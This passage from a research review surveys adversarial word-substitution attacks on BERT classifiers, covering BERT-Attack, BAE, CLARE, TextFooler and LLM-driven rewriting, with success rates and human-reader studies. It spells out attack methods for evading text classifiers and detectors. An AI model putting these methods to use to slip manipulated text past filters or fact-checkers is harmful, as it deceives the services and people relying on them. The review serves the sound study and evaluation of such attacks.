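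3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and submits the result to the classifier. If the label changes, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's logit the most and moves on to the next word.

Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces need an extra step because a prediction for one piece is not a whole word. For a word with t pieces and K candidates per piece, the attack lists all K^t combinations, ranks them by their perplexity under BERT and keeps the best K. With K = 50, a two-piece word has 2,500 combinations and a three-piece word has 125,000. The gain is modest: on Yelp reviews, the classifier's after-attack accuracy was 5.1% with this step and 7.1% when the attack skipped split words.

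### Why BERT-Attack leaves the word visible

Li, Ma and colleagues use the sentence "I like the cat" to explain why they don't mask the word they want to replace. If the attack masked "cat", "dog" would fit just as well, and nothing left in the sentence would make BERT rank words close in meaning to "cat" higher. Masking would also take more computation, because BERT would have to run again for every word.

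BERT can make predictions for a word that is not masked. Some of the tokens it had to predict in pre-training were visible, and some of those were wrong, so its prediction at a visible word depends on both the word and its surroundings. The top prediction is usually the word itself, so the attack uses the next most likely predictions as substitutes.

Research on lexical substitution, the task of suggesting replacements for a word in a given sentence, supports leaving the word visible. *Swords* (2021), a benchmark for this task, tested BERT with the word visible and with it masked. BERT did better with the word visible on all four scores. The smallest difference was 31.7 against 30.9, and the largest was 24.5 against 16.5.

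Hiding the original word only partly may work best. Li, Ma and colleagues cite a 2019 study in support of their choice, but that study partly hid the word by setting random entries of its vector to zero. *LexSubCon* (2021) reports that partial hiding worked better than hiding the word completely or not at all. This advantage may not be general, since *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (2022) found it on an older benchmark but not on Swords. *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of supplying information about the original word and finds that, done properly, this improves the suggestions substantially.

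### BERT-Attack against TextFooler

Li, Ma and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler on fine-tuned BERT classifiers, using 1,000 test texts per dataset. In each pair of figures, the BERT-Attack result comes first.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (business reviews) | 157 | 95.6% | 5.1% / 6.6% | 4.1% / 12.8% | 273 / 743 |
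| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 11.4% / 13.6% | 4.4% / 6.1% | 454 / 1,134 |
| AG News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 10.6% / 12.5% | 15.4% / 22.0% | 213 / 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 15.5% / 19.3% | 1.1% / 11.7% | 1,558 / 4,403 |

BERT-Attack and TextFooler leave the classifier with nearly the same accuracy, but in a Yelp review of average length, BERT-Attack changes about six words while TextFooler changes 20. BERT-Attack also needs little more than a third as many queries.

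The number of changed words varies little, from about six on Yelp to about ten on fake news, although the percentages make short texts look much harder to attack. Readers can easily miss six or seven changes in a page of text. In a news item of 43 words, that many changes affect more than one word in seven, and the average sentence similarity score on AG News was only 0.63.

The attack lowers accuracy more when it replaces the most important words first. On MultiNLI, the entailment dataset, accuracy fell to 7.9% with this order, to 20.2% when the attack chose words at random and to 27.2% when it started with the least important. As with TextFooler, altered long reviews transfer poorly between classifiers. Other networks still classified 71% to 87% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly, but only 43% to 60% of the altered MultiNLI pairs.

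Later comparisons confirm that BERT-Attack tends to change fewer words than TextFooler, but not that it succeeds more often. In *BESA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran both attacks on the same BERT classifiers. BERT-Attack succeeded on 63% of the MR film reviews and TextFooler on 74%. On long IMDB reviews, the rates were 85% and 94%. BERT-Attack changed fewer words on four of their five datasets. It was also slightly slower than TextFooler on IMDB, although Li, Ma and colleagues had measured it as more than twice as fast. Differences in similarity thresholds and software could explain much of the disagreement between the studies, so a gap of one or two points in the table is weak evidence that one attack is better.

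### Inserting and merging words

BAE ranks words by deleting them, as TextFooler does, and then masks them. It takes BERT's 50 most probable tokens for each mask and discards stop words, words of a different part of speech, and words that lower the sentence similarity score too far. On sentiment tasks, it also discards antonyms.

An attack can also use a masked language model to add words, by putting a mask between two existing words and having the model fill it. BAE's insert mode does this next to an important word. In one review, it added "lovely", "platform" and "pleasant" to produce "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". On MR, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 44.1% with replacements alone and to 32.1% with insertions alone. It fell to 20.3% when the attack could either replace or insert at each word, and to 19.2% when it did both.

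Insertions also get higher similarity scores, averaging 0.96 on MR against 0.87 for replacements. The gap is partly an artefact, since insertion keeps all the original words in their original order, but an added word can change the meaning as much as a replaced one.

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE, which can replace a word or insert one, as in "I recommend" becoming "I highly recommend". It adds a third operation, which merges two neighbouring words into one by covering both with a single mask, so that "New York" might become "York". CLARE merges words only within noun phrases, which keeps the result more grammatical.

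For each gap, CLARE considers only tokens z that meet two conditions:

- p(z | text with the gap) > 0.005
- sim(x, x with z in the gap) > 0.7

CLARE considers a token only if the masked model gives it a probability above 0.005 and the sentence similarity score is high enough. Since the probabilities add up to one, fewer than 200 tokens can meet the first condition. Of the tokens that meet both, CLARE picks the one that lowers the correct label's probability the most. It does this for every position before changing the text, then applies the changes in order, starting with those that lower the probability most, until the label flips. BERT-Attack and BAE choose positions before finding replacements, which may be why CLARE succeeded slightly more often than BERT-Attack even when restricted to replacements (66.7% against 63.4% on AG News). When CLARE could also use insertions and merges, it reached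 79.1%.

One of CLARE's edits could not have come from any synonym table. A news item said that Sprint was in talks with Qualcomm about using a network "the chipmaker is building". CLARE merged "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm", which is correct because the phrase refers to Qualcomm.

Several later attacks kept these sources of words and improved the search. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) combines CLARE's three operations with a beam search, which follows several partly altered versions of the text at once. BESA masks words as BAE does but tries different combinations of changes, sometimes accepting a bad one to avoid getting stuck. Against BERT on IMDB, BESA succeeded with 99.8% of reviews and changed 2.7% of the words, while BAE succeeded with 89.9% and changed 4.8%. BESA took over seven times as long as BAE.

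### How well the substitutes fit

Li, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of successful adversarial examples, and counted the grammar errors that each attack added. They also built a version of TextFooler that uses GPT-2 to discard substitutes that don't fit the sentence.

| Attack | Success on Yelp | Perplexity | Added errors | Success on AG News | Perplexity | Added errors |
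|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 163 | 1.23 | 56.1% | 331 | 1.43 |
| TextFooler with GPT-2 | 34.0% | 90 | 1.21 | 23.1% | 145 | 1.07 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 91 | 0.27 | 63.4% | 91 | 0.25 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 84 | 0.25 | 79.1% | 86 | 0.17 |

These are the best automatic results in favour of the second premise. The two attacks with masked models produce far more predictable text than TextFooler and add at most about a fifth as many grammar errors. Filtering the table's suggestions through GPT-2 makes them about as predictable as BERT-Attack's on Yelp, but more than halves the success rate. The table seems to contain too few words that both suit the sentence and mislead the classifier.

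The altered texts are still less natural than the originals, which had a perplexity of 52 on Yelp and 63 on AG News. Perplexity also makes the altered texts look somewhat more natural than they are, because the attacks substitute words that one language model rates as probable, and another language model is likely to rate them similarly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested CLARE without the probability condition, so that it could use any word that passed the similarity check. Its success rate on AG News rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled, to 163, and the number of added errors quadrupled. The masked model therefore makes the attack less successful but its output more fluent, so any threat from pre-training in this kind of attack has to come from the fluency.

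### Words that fit but change the meaning

A word that fits the gap may differ in meaning from the original. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the candidates can be antonyms of the original word or irrelevant to it.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often it happens. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and collected 30 candidate substitutes for each word from each of three sources: TextFooler's table, BERT with the word visible, and BERT with the word masked. They looked up every candidate in WordNet, a dictionary database that lists synonyms for each sense of a word. The table gives the average number of each type of candidate among the 30.

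| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's table | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |

When the word is masked, about one in twelve of the substitutes BERT suggests is a true synonym, and nearly as many are antonyms. The synonym table has faults, but its proportion of true synonyms is almost three times as high.

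The figures overstate the problem in two ways. WordNet is strict. It lists only "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of praising something, and it would class "Qualcomm" as unrelated to "chipmaker". The sample also favours the table, because it contains only words that TextFooler had already replaced from it. Neither bias explains much of the difference between the two versions of BERT, which agrees with the Swords results. Correcting for either bias would also not turn 28 unrelated words out of 30 into mostly good ones.

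Masked language models fail to preserve the meaning of the word they replace, and a dictionary that ignores context does not solve this problem. Chiang and Lee also examined PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes directly from WordNet. Of 26,600 replacements, only 20% were synonyms in the right sense and 75% were synonyms in a wrong one, such as "urge" for "recommend" in a film review.

Keeping the original meaning then depends on the filters, and the usual one, a sentence similarity score, is weak. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing them with random common words left it at roughly 0.8 or higher. TextFooler's adjusted word vectors are better at separating antonyms from right-sense synonyms, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they score only 0.63 at separating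 wrong-sense synonyms from right-sense ones. An attack can therefore avoid replacing "good" with "bad" fairly reliably, but BERT-Attack tries to filter out antonyms only on sentiment tasks.

Subtler changes get through, and the papers present some of them as successes. BERT-Attack changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", which is a different claim. CLARE changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened". In the Sprint story, besides the correct merger, CLARE changed "live television" to "cable television". The story is still about technology, so the topic label is still correct and the classifier has made a real mistake. But the sentence now reports something false, so an attacker trying to get a particular message past a filter would have failed.

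*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses BERT to compare words in context instead of filling a gap, which keeps substitutes closer to the original sense. It collects up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word and stores the vector that BERT produces for the word in each sentence. To replace a word, the attack looks for stored vectors close to the word's own vector in its sentence. For "experienced" in "experienced sales rep" it finds "skilled" and "trained", and for "what I've experienced here" it finds "encountered" and "saw". The attack lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews with five possible ratings from 70.6% to 2.4% while changing fewer than 5% of the words. However, it needs white-box access, and it can also use typing errors and WordNet synonyms, so BERT's vectors may not account for all of its success.

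### Attacking BERT with its own predictions

The results suggest that BERT's predictions are not especially effective for attacking BERT classifiers. BAE's replace mode lowered accuracy further than TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons against the two older networks, but on only one of seven datasets against BERT.

Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute this to shared parameters. The classifier and the masked model started from the same weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. Words that the masked model treats as interchangeable in a sentence may therefore have similar effects inside the classifier, and swapping them may barely change the classification token's vector.

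Two later experiments also suggest that a masked model's substitutes work less well against the same model. In Yang, Liu and colleagues' tests, BAE did better relative to TextFooler against RoBERTa than against BERT, by four to eight percentage points on all four datasets with both targets. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested CLARE against a BERT classifier. When BERT supplied the words, CLARE succeeded on 78.4% of AG News texts and changed 8.3% of the words. When a RoBERTa of similar size supplied them, it succeeded on 79.3% and changed 6.3%. Li, Zhang and colleagues also suspect that a model's own information is less useful against it. However, RoBERTa may simply be better at guessing words, and the difference in success is tiny.

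An attacker therefore does no worse, and may do slightly better, by using a different model from the one the classifier is based on. Hiding which pre-trained model a service uses would give little protection against these attacks.

### A stronger attack without a masked model

A strong word-substitution attack still does not need a masked model. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) introduced GAversary, which uses fixed word vectors and a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered versions of the text. In each round it favours the versions closest to changing the label, combines their changes at random and adds new ones. For each new change, it uses the vectors of up to four words on either side to estimate what belongs in the gap. Among words with nearby vectors, it then chooses the one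 that pushes the classifier furthest towards the wrong answer.

On MR, GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5%. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE, and needed 133 queries per text instead of 63. On AG News, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 73.2% with GAversary and to 81.6% with BAE. Singh and colleagues say that GAversary changes just under twice as many words as BAE, though against BERT the increase was between a half and two-thirds.

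One of their examples shows the trade-off between the two kinds of source. A review praised a film as a "powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". BAE changed "powerful" to "short", which reads naturally but removes the praise. GAversary changed "powerful" to "emphatic" and "dramatic" to "whopping", which keeps some of the praise but sounds unnatural in a review.

The AG News results are also a reason to be cautious about reported success rates. BAE and BERT-Attack both take their substitute words from BERT, but BAE lowered BERT's accuracy by less than 14 points, while BERT-Attack lowered it by almost 84 points on the same kind of news item. The average similarity score was 0.93 for BAE's texts and 0.63 for BERT-Attack's. BAE's stricter limits probably account for most of the difference. If so, most of BERT-Attack's successes on short news items depend on changes that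 a stricter check would reject.

### Rewriting by large language models

Since 2025, researchers have also used chatbots to rewrite whole sentences. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) tested this on systems that check claims against evidence, and *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same design more fully. One copy of GPT-4o rewrites a claim, and another revises the first one's instructions after each failure. The attack uses only the labels the system outputs and makes at most ten attempts per claim. A rewrite counts only if it scores high enough on two automatic similarity measures and passes checks by GPT-4o and a smaller version of it for unchanged meaning and readable English.

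The attack succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against three modern fact-checking systems and on 97% against an older one that matches keywords. Most of this success came from the rewriting itself, since the rates on the modern systems were still 15% to 36% without revised instructions. The attack cost 30 to 50 cents per claim. CLARE and TextFooler never exceeded 4% on the modern systems.

That comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of the substitute words than it seems. Word-substitution attacks need scores, which the target systems do not reveal, so Bethany and colleagues ran CLARE and TextFooler against their own RoBERTa classifier and then tried the results on the targets. They also limited the attacks to ten queries, whereas BERT-Attack, for example, uses more than 200 on a short news item. The targets were systems that search for evidence and then reason about it, rather than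 BERT classifiers, and a rewrite can disrupt either step.

Still, the results weaken the link between the threat and masked-word pre-training. GPT-4o was trained to predict the next word, and it can restructure a sentence in ways that a model filling single gaps cannot. Its successful rewrites had a perplexity of 73 to 111, compared with 207 for the original claims, so a check for unusual wording would be more likely to flag the originals.

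Rewriting a text can still change its meaning. The successful rewrites were longer and harder to read than the originals, and they often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", which weaken a claim. These rewrites passed the automatic checks for equivalence, but Bethany and colleagues had calibrated their similarity thresholds on other pairs of claims and did not have people judge the successful attacks.

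## Whether readers notice the changed words

A masked language model's substitutes do well on perplexity and grammar counts, but both are automatic measures, and the third premise is about people. To test it, researchers have measured suspicion and validity, and some have asked people directly whether the meaning stayed the same. The results of the larger studies have been much less favourable to the attacks than the ratings in the attack papers.

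### Ratings in the attack papers

Garg and Ramakrishnan had three people judge 100 test texts from each of three datasets, shuffled together with the adversarial examples that BAE and TextFooler had made. The judges first read 50 other originals to get used to the style, then scored each text from 1 (certainly adversarial) to 5 (certainly original). On one dataset, the originals averaged 4.26, BAE's replacements 3.91 (close to "likely an original sample") and TextFooler's 3.17 (near neutral). The judges also gave the correct sentiment label to 90% to 96% of the originals, 84% to 85% of BAE's texts and 79% to 83% of TextFooler's.

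Li, Ma and colleagues also had three judges assess BERT-Attack, using 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. On IMDB, the judges' majority label was correct for 91% of the original reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MultiNLI, the share of correct labels fell from 90% to 70%. Grammar ratings dropped by only 0.2 and 0.4 on a five-point scale, but the judges did not say whether the texts looked altered.

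These ratings support the premise, but they come from only three judges, who worked for the people who built the attack. This is typical of the field. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists fifteen attack papers. Three used no human judges, eight used two to six, and only three asked whether the texts seemed suspicious.

### Asking directly about meaning

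Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, used crowdworkers to test whether readers notice the changed words. They studied TextFooler against BERT and an older genetic-algorithm attack against an LSTM. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and collected ten answers on each.

The answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. The crowdsourcing site's ready-made form asks how similar two sentences are, and people tend to call sentences similar if they share most of their words. Morris and colleagues instead highlighted the differences and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). The workers often disagreed with one another,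 and on a typical example only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

An automatic grammar checker found that 38% of the changes introduced errors. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Verb-form errors like "can't compares" occurred 25 times in the original texts and 328 times in the altered ones.

The workers also guessed whether each of the short MR film reviews was real or computer-altered. They judged that 57% of the reviews changed by TextFooler and 19% of the originals were altered.

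Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. Each replacement had to have a word-vector cosine of at least 0.9 with the original word, the whole text had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and the grammar checker had to find no new errors. With these limits, the average meaning rating rose to about 4, but the attack rarely worked.

| Texts | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
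|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

On the two entailment datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, success fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%.

The limit on word vectors caused most of the drop in the attack's success. Without it, success on MR went back up to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. A more thorough search with a genetic algorithm reached only 12.0% on MR under the same limits, despite using about 160 times as many queries. The attack seems to fail because few acceptable synonyms change the classifier's answer, not because the search misses them.

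The adversarial examples that remain are a real problem for BERT. In one of them, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched the classifier's answer from negative to positive. Few readers would notice the change. The strict limits probably also lead to an undercount of such cases, because they reject some lower-scoring changes that people would accept.

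### Rating one substitution at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers whether individual word substitutions preserved the meaning. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG News and for Yelp reviews of under 80 words, and sampled 100 substitutions from each attack. Workers saw the original and altered fragments one above the other, with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated each substitution from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved.

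| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 | Attack success, AG News | Attack success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | 14.3% | 31.5% |

The two attacks that use a masked language model, BERT-Attack and BAE, have the lowest ratings. Workers also rated pairs of words without any context. PWWS averaged 3.83 without context but 2.70 with it, because many of its synonyms have the wrong sense for the sentence. Only BERT-Attack and BAE were rated higher with context, and the increases were slight, from 2.27 to 2.55 for BERT-Attack and from 1.64 to 1.85 for BAE.

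Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an adversarial example as valid only if every change in it is valid. (This is stricter than validity in the sense of keeping the label.) They estimate the share of valid examples as

P(valid) = Σ_i p(i) · v^i

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, and v is the chance that a single change is valid. For TextFooler, v is 0.24. A text with one changed word then has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has 0.24², or 5.8%, and a text with five has less than 0.1%. Suppose that an attack changes one word in 12% of its successful texts, two in 15% and five in the rest. The estimate is

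0.12 × 0.24 + 0.15 × 0.058 + 0.73 × 0.0008 ≈ 0.038

About 4% of the successful attacks would then be valid, and most of those would change only one word. Using the real counts of changed words, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of successful attacks are valid for TextFooler, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

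The formula assumes that the changes in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but think it makes their estimate too high, partly because a reader who sees several changes is less likely to accept the text as a whole. But the assumption could also make the estimate too low, because valid changes probably cluster: some texts have many words with close synonyms and others have hardly any. In the extreme case, every text would contain either only valid changes or only invalid ones, and roughly 24% of TextFooler's successes would be valid however many words it changed. The true figure for TextFooler could therefore be well above 4%. For BAE, clustering hardly matters, because even the extreme case gives only about 3%.

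Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changed words because people who compare two long texts tend not to examine small differences. Highlighting is reasonable in a test of meaning, and the 96% to 99% figure is strong evidence that the substitutes change the meaning, but it can't show whether readers would notice them. A worker who sees "great" above a highlighted "decent" may well say that the meaning has changed, while a customer who reads only the altered review would notice nothing.

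### Why BAE did so badly in the re-run

BAE's success rate on Yelp was 31.5% in this experiment, but the accuracies Garg and Ramakrishnan report for their own Yelp reviews work out to a success rate of 67%. The main reason is probably the sentence similarity threshold, which was 0.8 in the BAE paper but 0.936 in the TextAttack version that Hauser and colleagues ran. The texts also differed, averaging 12 words in the BAE paper and 46 in the re-run.

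TextFooler's check is looser than its threshold suggests because it compares each new version of the text with the previous version, not the original. The text can therefore drift from the original a little at a time. When Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare every version with the original, at the same threshold, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With higher thresholds for both words and sentences, the rates fell to 7.5% and 11.1%, close to what Morris and colleagues found.

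Checking individual words reduces the success of attacks with masked models even more. Hauser and colleagues set a lenient limit, requiring every replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word in TextFooler's table of vectors. BERT-Attack's success rate fell to 20.7% on AG News and 49.5% on Yelp, and BAE's fell below 0.5% on both. Almost none of the words BAE relies on are even loosely related to the words they replace. This test favours TextFooler because it uses TextFooler's own vectors, but the crowdworkers' ratings show the same pattern.

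### A survey of 378 readers

The largest of these studies also tests the third premise most directly. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers for film and business reviews, then showed the resulting texts to 378 adults. They recruited 200 participants through a crowdsourcing platform and the rest through university networks and social media.

The questionnaire began by explaining that a program may have altered some of the texts by replacing words. It then had three parts:

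1. Each participant read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order, and never saw two versions of the same text. For each, they chose a sentiment label, rated the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. They saw four more altered texts, learned how many words the program had changed in each, and tried to find them.
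3. They saw the same four texts next to the originals and judged whether the meaning had survived.

Readers suspected changes in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. They correctly labeled 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They found 45% of the changed words in the texts they suspected, and 52% when they knew how many to look for.

Readers suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 26% of those they rated "very clear". They were also more suspicious when more words had changed, but the number of changed words made no measurable difference to whether they gave the correct label. This is probably because one badly chosen word is enough to reverse a reader's judgment.

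Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors do not explain readers' suspicion, but they may have misread their own figures. Their questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar. They report a suspicion rate of 44.6% when readers answered "yes" and 73.0% when they answered "no", which would mean that readers were more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors.

### Natural wording, different meaning

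The average hides large differences between the attacks.

| Attack | Masked language model | Readers suspected it | Correct label | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | yes | 50.6% | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | yes | 55.9% | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| BERT-Attack | yes | 63.9% | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| TextFooler | no | 61.5% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | no | 65.5% | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| Kuleshov | no | 63.9% | 86.8% | 2.09 |
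| PSO | no | 68.5% | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| IGA | no | 59.1% | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| FGA | no | 46.5% | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| Original texts | – | 21.4% | 88.8% | – |

BAE's texts read more naturally than TextFooler's, as the BAE paper said. But readers gave them the correct label only 55.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. In nearly half of BAE's successes, then, the reader's answer changed along with the classifier's, which makes those texts useless to an attacker.

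Readers gave BERT-Attack's texts the correct label more often than BAE's, as one would expect from an attack that leaves the original word visible, but they suspected its texts slightly more often than TextFooler's. That 2.4-point difference could easily be chance, because each attack received only about 210 judgements. Chance would not easily explain the 30-point gap between how often readers labelled BAE's and TextFooler's texts correctly.

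On a simple average, readers suspected 57% of the texts from the three attacks that use masked models and labelled 61% correctly. For the other six attacks, they suspected 61% and labelled 80% correctly. Contextual substitutes are therefore slightly more natural but preserve much less of the meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues do not report how often a text both escaped suspicion and kept its label. If the two were independent, about 27% of BAE's successes would meet both conditions, compared with 26% for BERT-Attack, 33% for TextFooler and 45% for FGA. For unaltered texts, the figure would be 70%. These rough estimates do not suggest that masked language models produce more usable adversarial examples than older methods.

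FGA, the best of the nine by this measure, is a faster version of the genetic attack that Morris and colleagues tested. It looks for words with similar vectors, and the attack it is based on uses an ordinary language model to score the results. FGA's lead may be partly due to the survey's limit on changed words, which was 20% for FGA texts and 40% for most other attacks. But IGA had the same 20% limit, and readers suspected 59% of its texts.

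### How far the survey carries over

Readers who expect altered texts will find more of them than people reading their email. Participants in the survey had been told what to look for, and half of the texts in the first part were altered. The 60% suspicion rate probably overstates how often people would suspect a text in ordinary reading.

The survey results also don't show that people can protect a service by reporting texts that look odd to them, since readers suspected about a fifth of the unaltered texts. If one message in a hundred were altered and readers behaved as they did in the survey, about 97% of the messages they suspected would be unaltered.

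In *RedHerring Attack* (2025), three annotators saw texts alongside an automatic detector's verdicts. They agreed with the detector on 67% of the texts that PWWS had altered and 87% of the unaltered ones. If the detector was usually right, these figures are comparable to the 65.5% and 79% in the larger survey, although seeing the verdicts may have swayed the annotators.

Length is a more serious limitation. The survey used texts of at most 50 words, with equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered ones. Readers of a long review have far more unaltered text to go by. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *LBA*. They had ten volunteers label reviews altered by five synonym attacks, which tried to mislead BERT using only its predicted labels. The volunteers labelled 63% to 70% of the short MR reviews correctly, depending on the attack. For the much longer IMDB reviews, they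 labelled 87% to 91% correctly for four of the five attacks and 64% for the weakest.

Changes may also be harder to spot in long texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) asked people with experience of academic writing to pick out the altered paragraph in research papers. Synonym substitutions were hard to find even though the annotators knew that somebody had tampered with the paper. The attacks targeted a chatbot that reviews papers, not a BERT classifier, but a reader has the same task in either case.

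The survey also covered only sentiment, where a single adjective can determine the label. Validity would probably be higher on topic classification, where the label rarely depends on one word. But awkward words may stand out more in a news report than in an informal review. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest repeating the study with more formal texts.

### Similarity scores and human judgement

When Hauser and colleagues re-ran four attacks, BAE had the strictest sentence similarity threshold, 0.936, but people rated its substitutions lowest. BERT-Attack had a threshold of only 0.2, and people rated its substitutions higher. Garg and Ramakrishnan saw the same mismatch in their own results. When BAE inserted words as well as replacing them, its similarity scores were higher than with replacements alone, but the judges labelled the texts less accurately on all three datasets.

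Across the 400 substitutions that workers rated in context, Hauser and colleagues found that those with higher similarity scores were more likely to be valid, whether the scores compared word vectors or whole sentences. This is compatible with BAE's poor results, because a filter can improve the odds considerably and still let through mostly bad substitutes if nearly all the candidates are bad. The attack worsens the problem by searching through many candidates for any that pass the filter and change the label.

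Morris makes the best case for similarity scores in the paper on second-order adversarial examples. Morris replaced three words per text with antonyms and counted how often the similarity score still passed the threshold, then compared this with how often synonym swaps misled a classifier under the same threshold. At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often, so Morris suggests that most adversarial examples may be genuine mistakes by the classifier. However, the comparison assumes that every WordNet synonym preserves the meaning. That is hard to accept because Chiang and Lee found that only a fifth of PWWS's replacements were synonyms in the right sense.

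Automatic grammar checks are also a poor substitute for readers. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people said that the attack had added errors to 40.6% of the altered texts, but a grammar checker found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. A sentence can also be grammatical but make no sense. In an example from *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), the attack changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

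Recent attack papers have begun to use chatbots as judges. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to compare texts from rival attacks for naturalness, meaning and grammar. Chatbots seem to work as judges at least for sentiment labels. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same labelling task as their volunteers, and its accuracy was within about four points of theirs for all five attacks on both datasets, although the two judged separate batches of texts. GPT-4o also rated only 38% of the short reviews altered by the best of these attacks as fully understood. The volunteers did not answer that question, so this experiment does not show whether chatbots and people agree on which texts read oddly.

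### Statements rewritten by large language models

A chatbot that rewrites a whole text avoids leaving a single odd word that stands out. The best evidence from human readers comes from lie detection research, which tests whether classifiers can tell true stories from invented ones.

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had GPT-4-turbo rewrite invented stories to seem true. When the rewrite was meant for human readers, people rated true and invented stories almost the same. When it was meant for a machine, a fine-tuned language model's accuracy fell to chance (51%). Rewrites meant for one audience but tested on the other worked much less well, leaving people above chance and the machines at 63% to 78%. This is a significant obstacle for the attacker in the five-premise argument, who has to deceive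 both with one text. The participants knew that some stories were invented but learned about the rewriting only afterwards, which is closer to real life than asking them to look for altered words.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had the language model Llama 3.3 and several hundred people attack a classifier based on ModernBERT, a BERT-type model. The classifier was 78% accurate at telling true stories from invented ones. The attackers had up to ten attempts at each story and saw the classifier's scores after each attempt. Llama made 90.6% of the invented stories pass as true, but only 4.2% of the true stories pass as invented. People succeeded with 52.7% of the invented stories and 52.2% of the true ones.

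Much of Llama's success came from simple paraphrasing. A single plain paraphrase made 35.4% of the invented stories pass as true, even though the instructions didn't mention deception. When the instructions stated the goal, a single attempt raised this to 53.8%.

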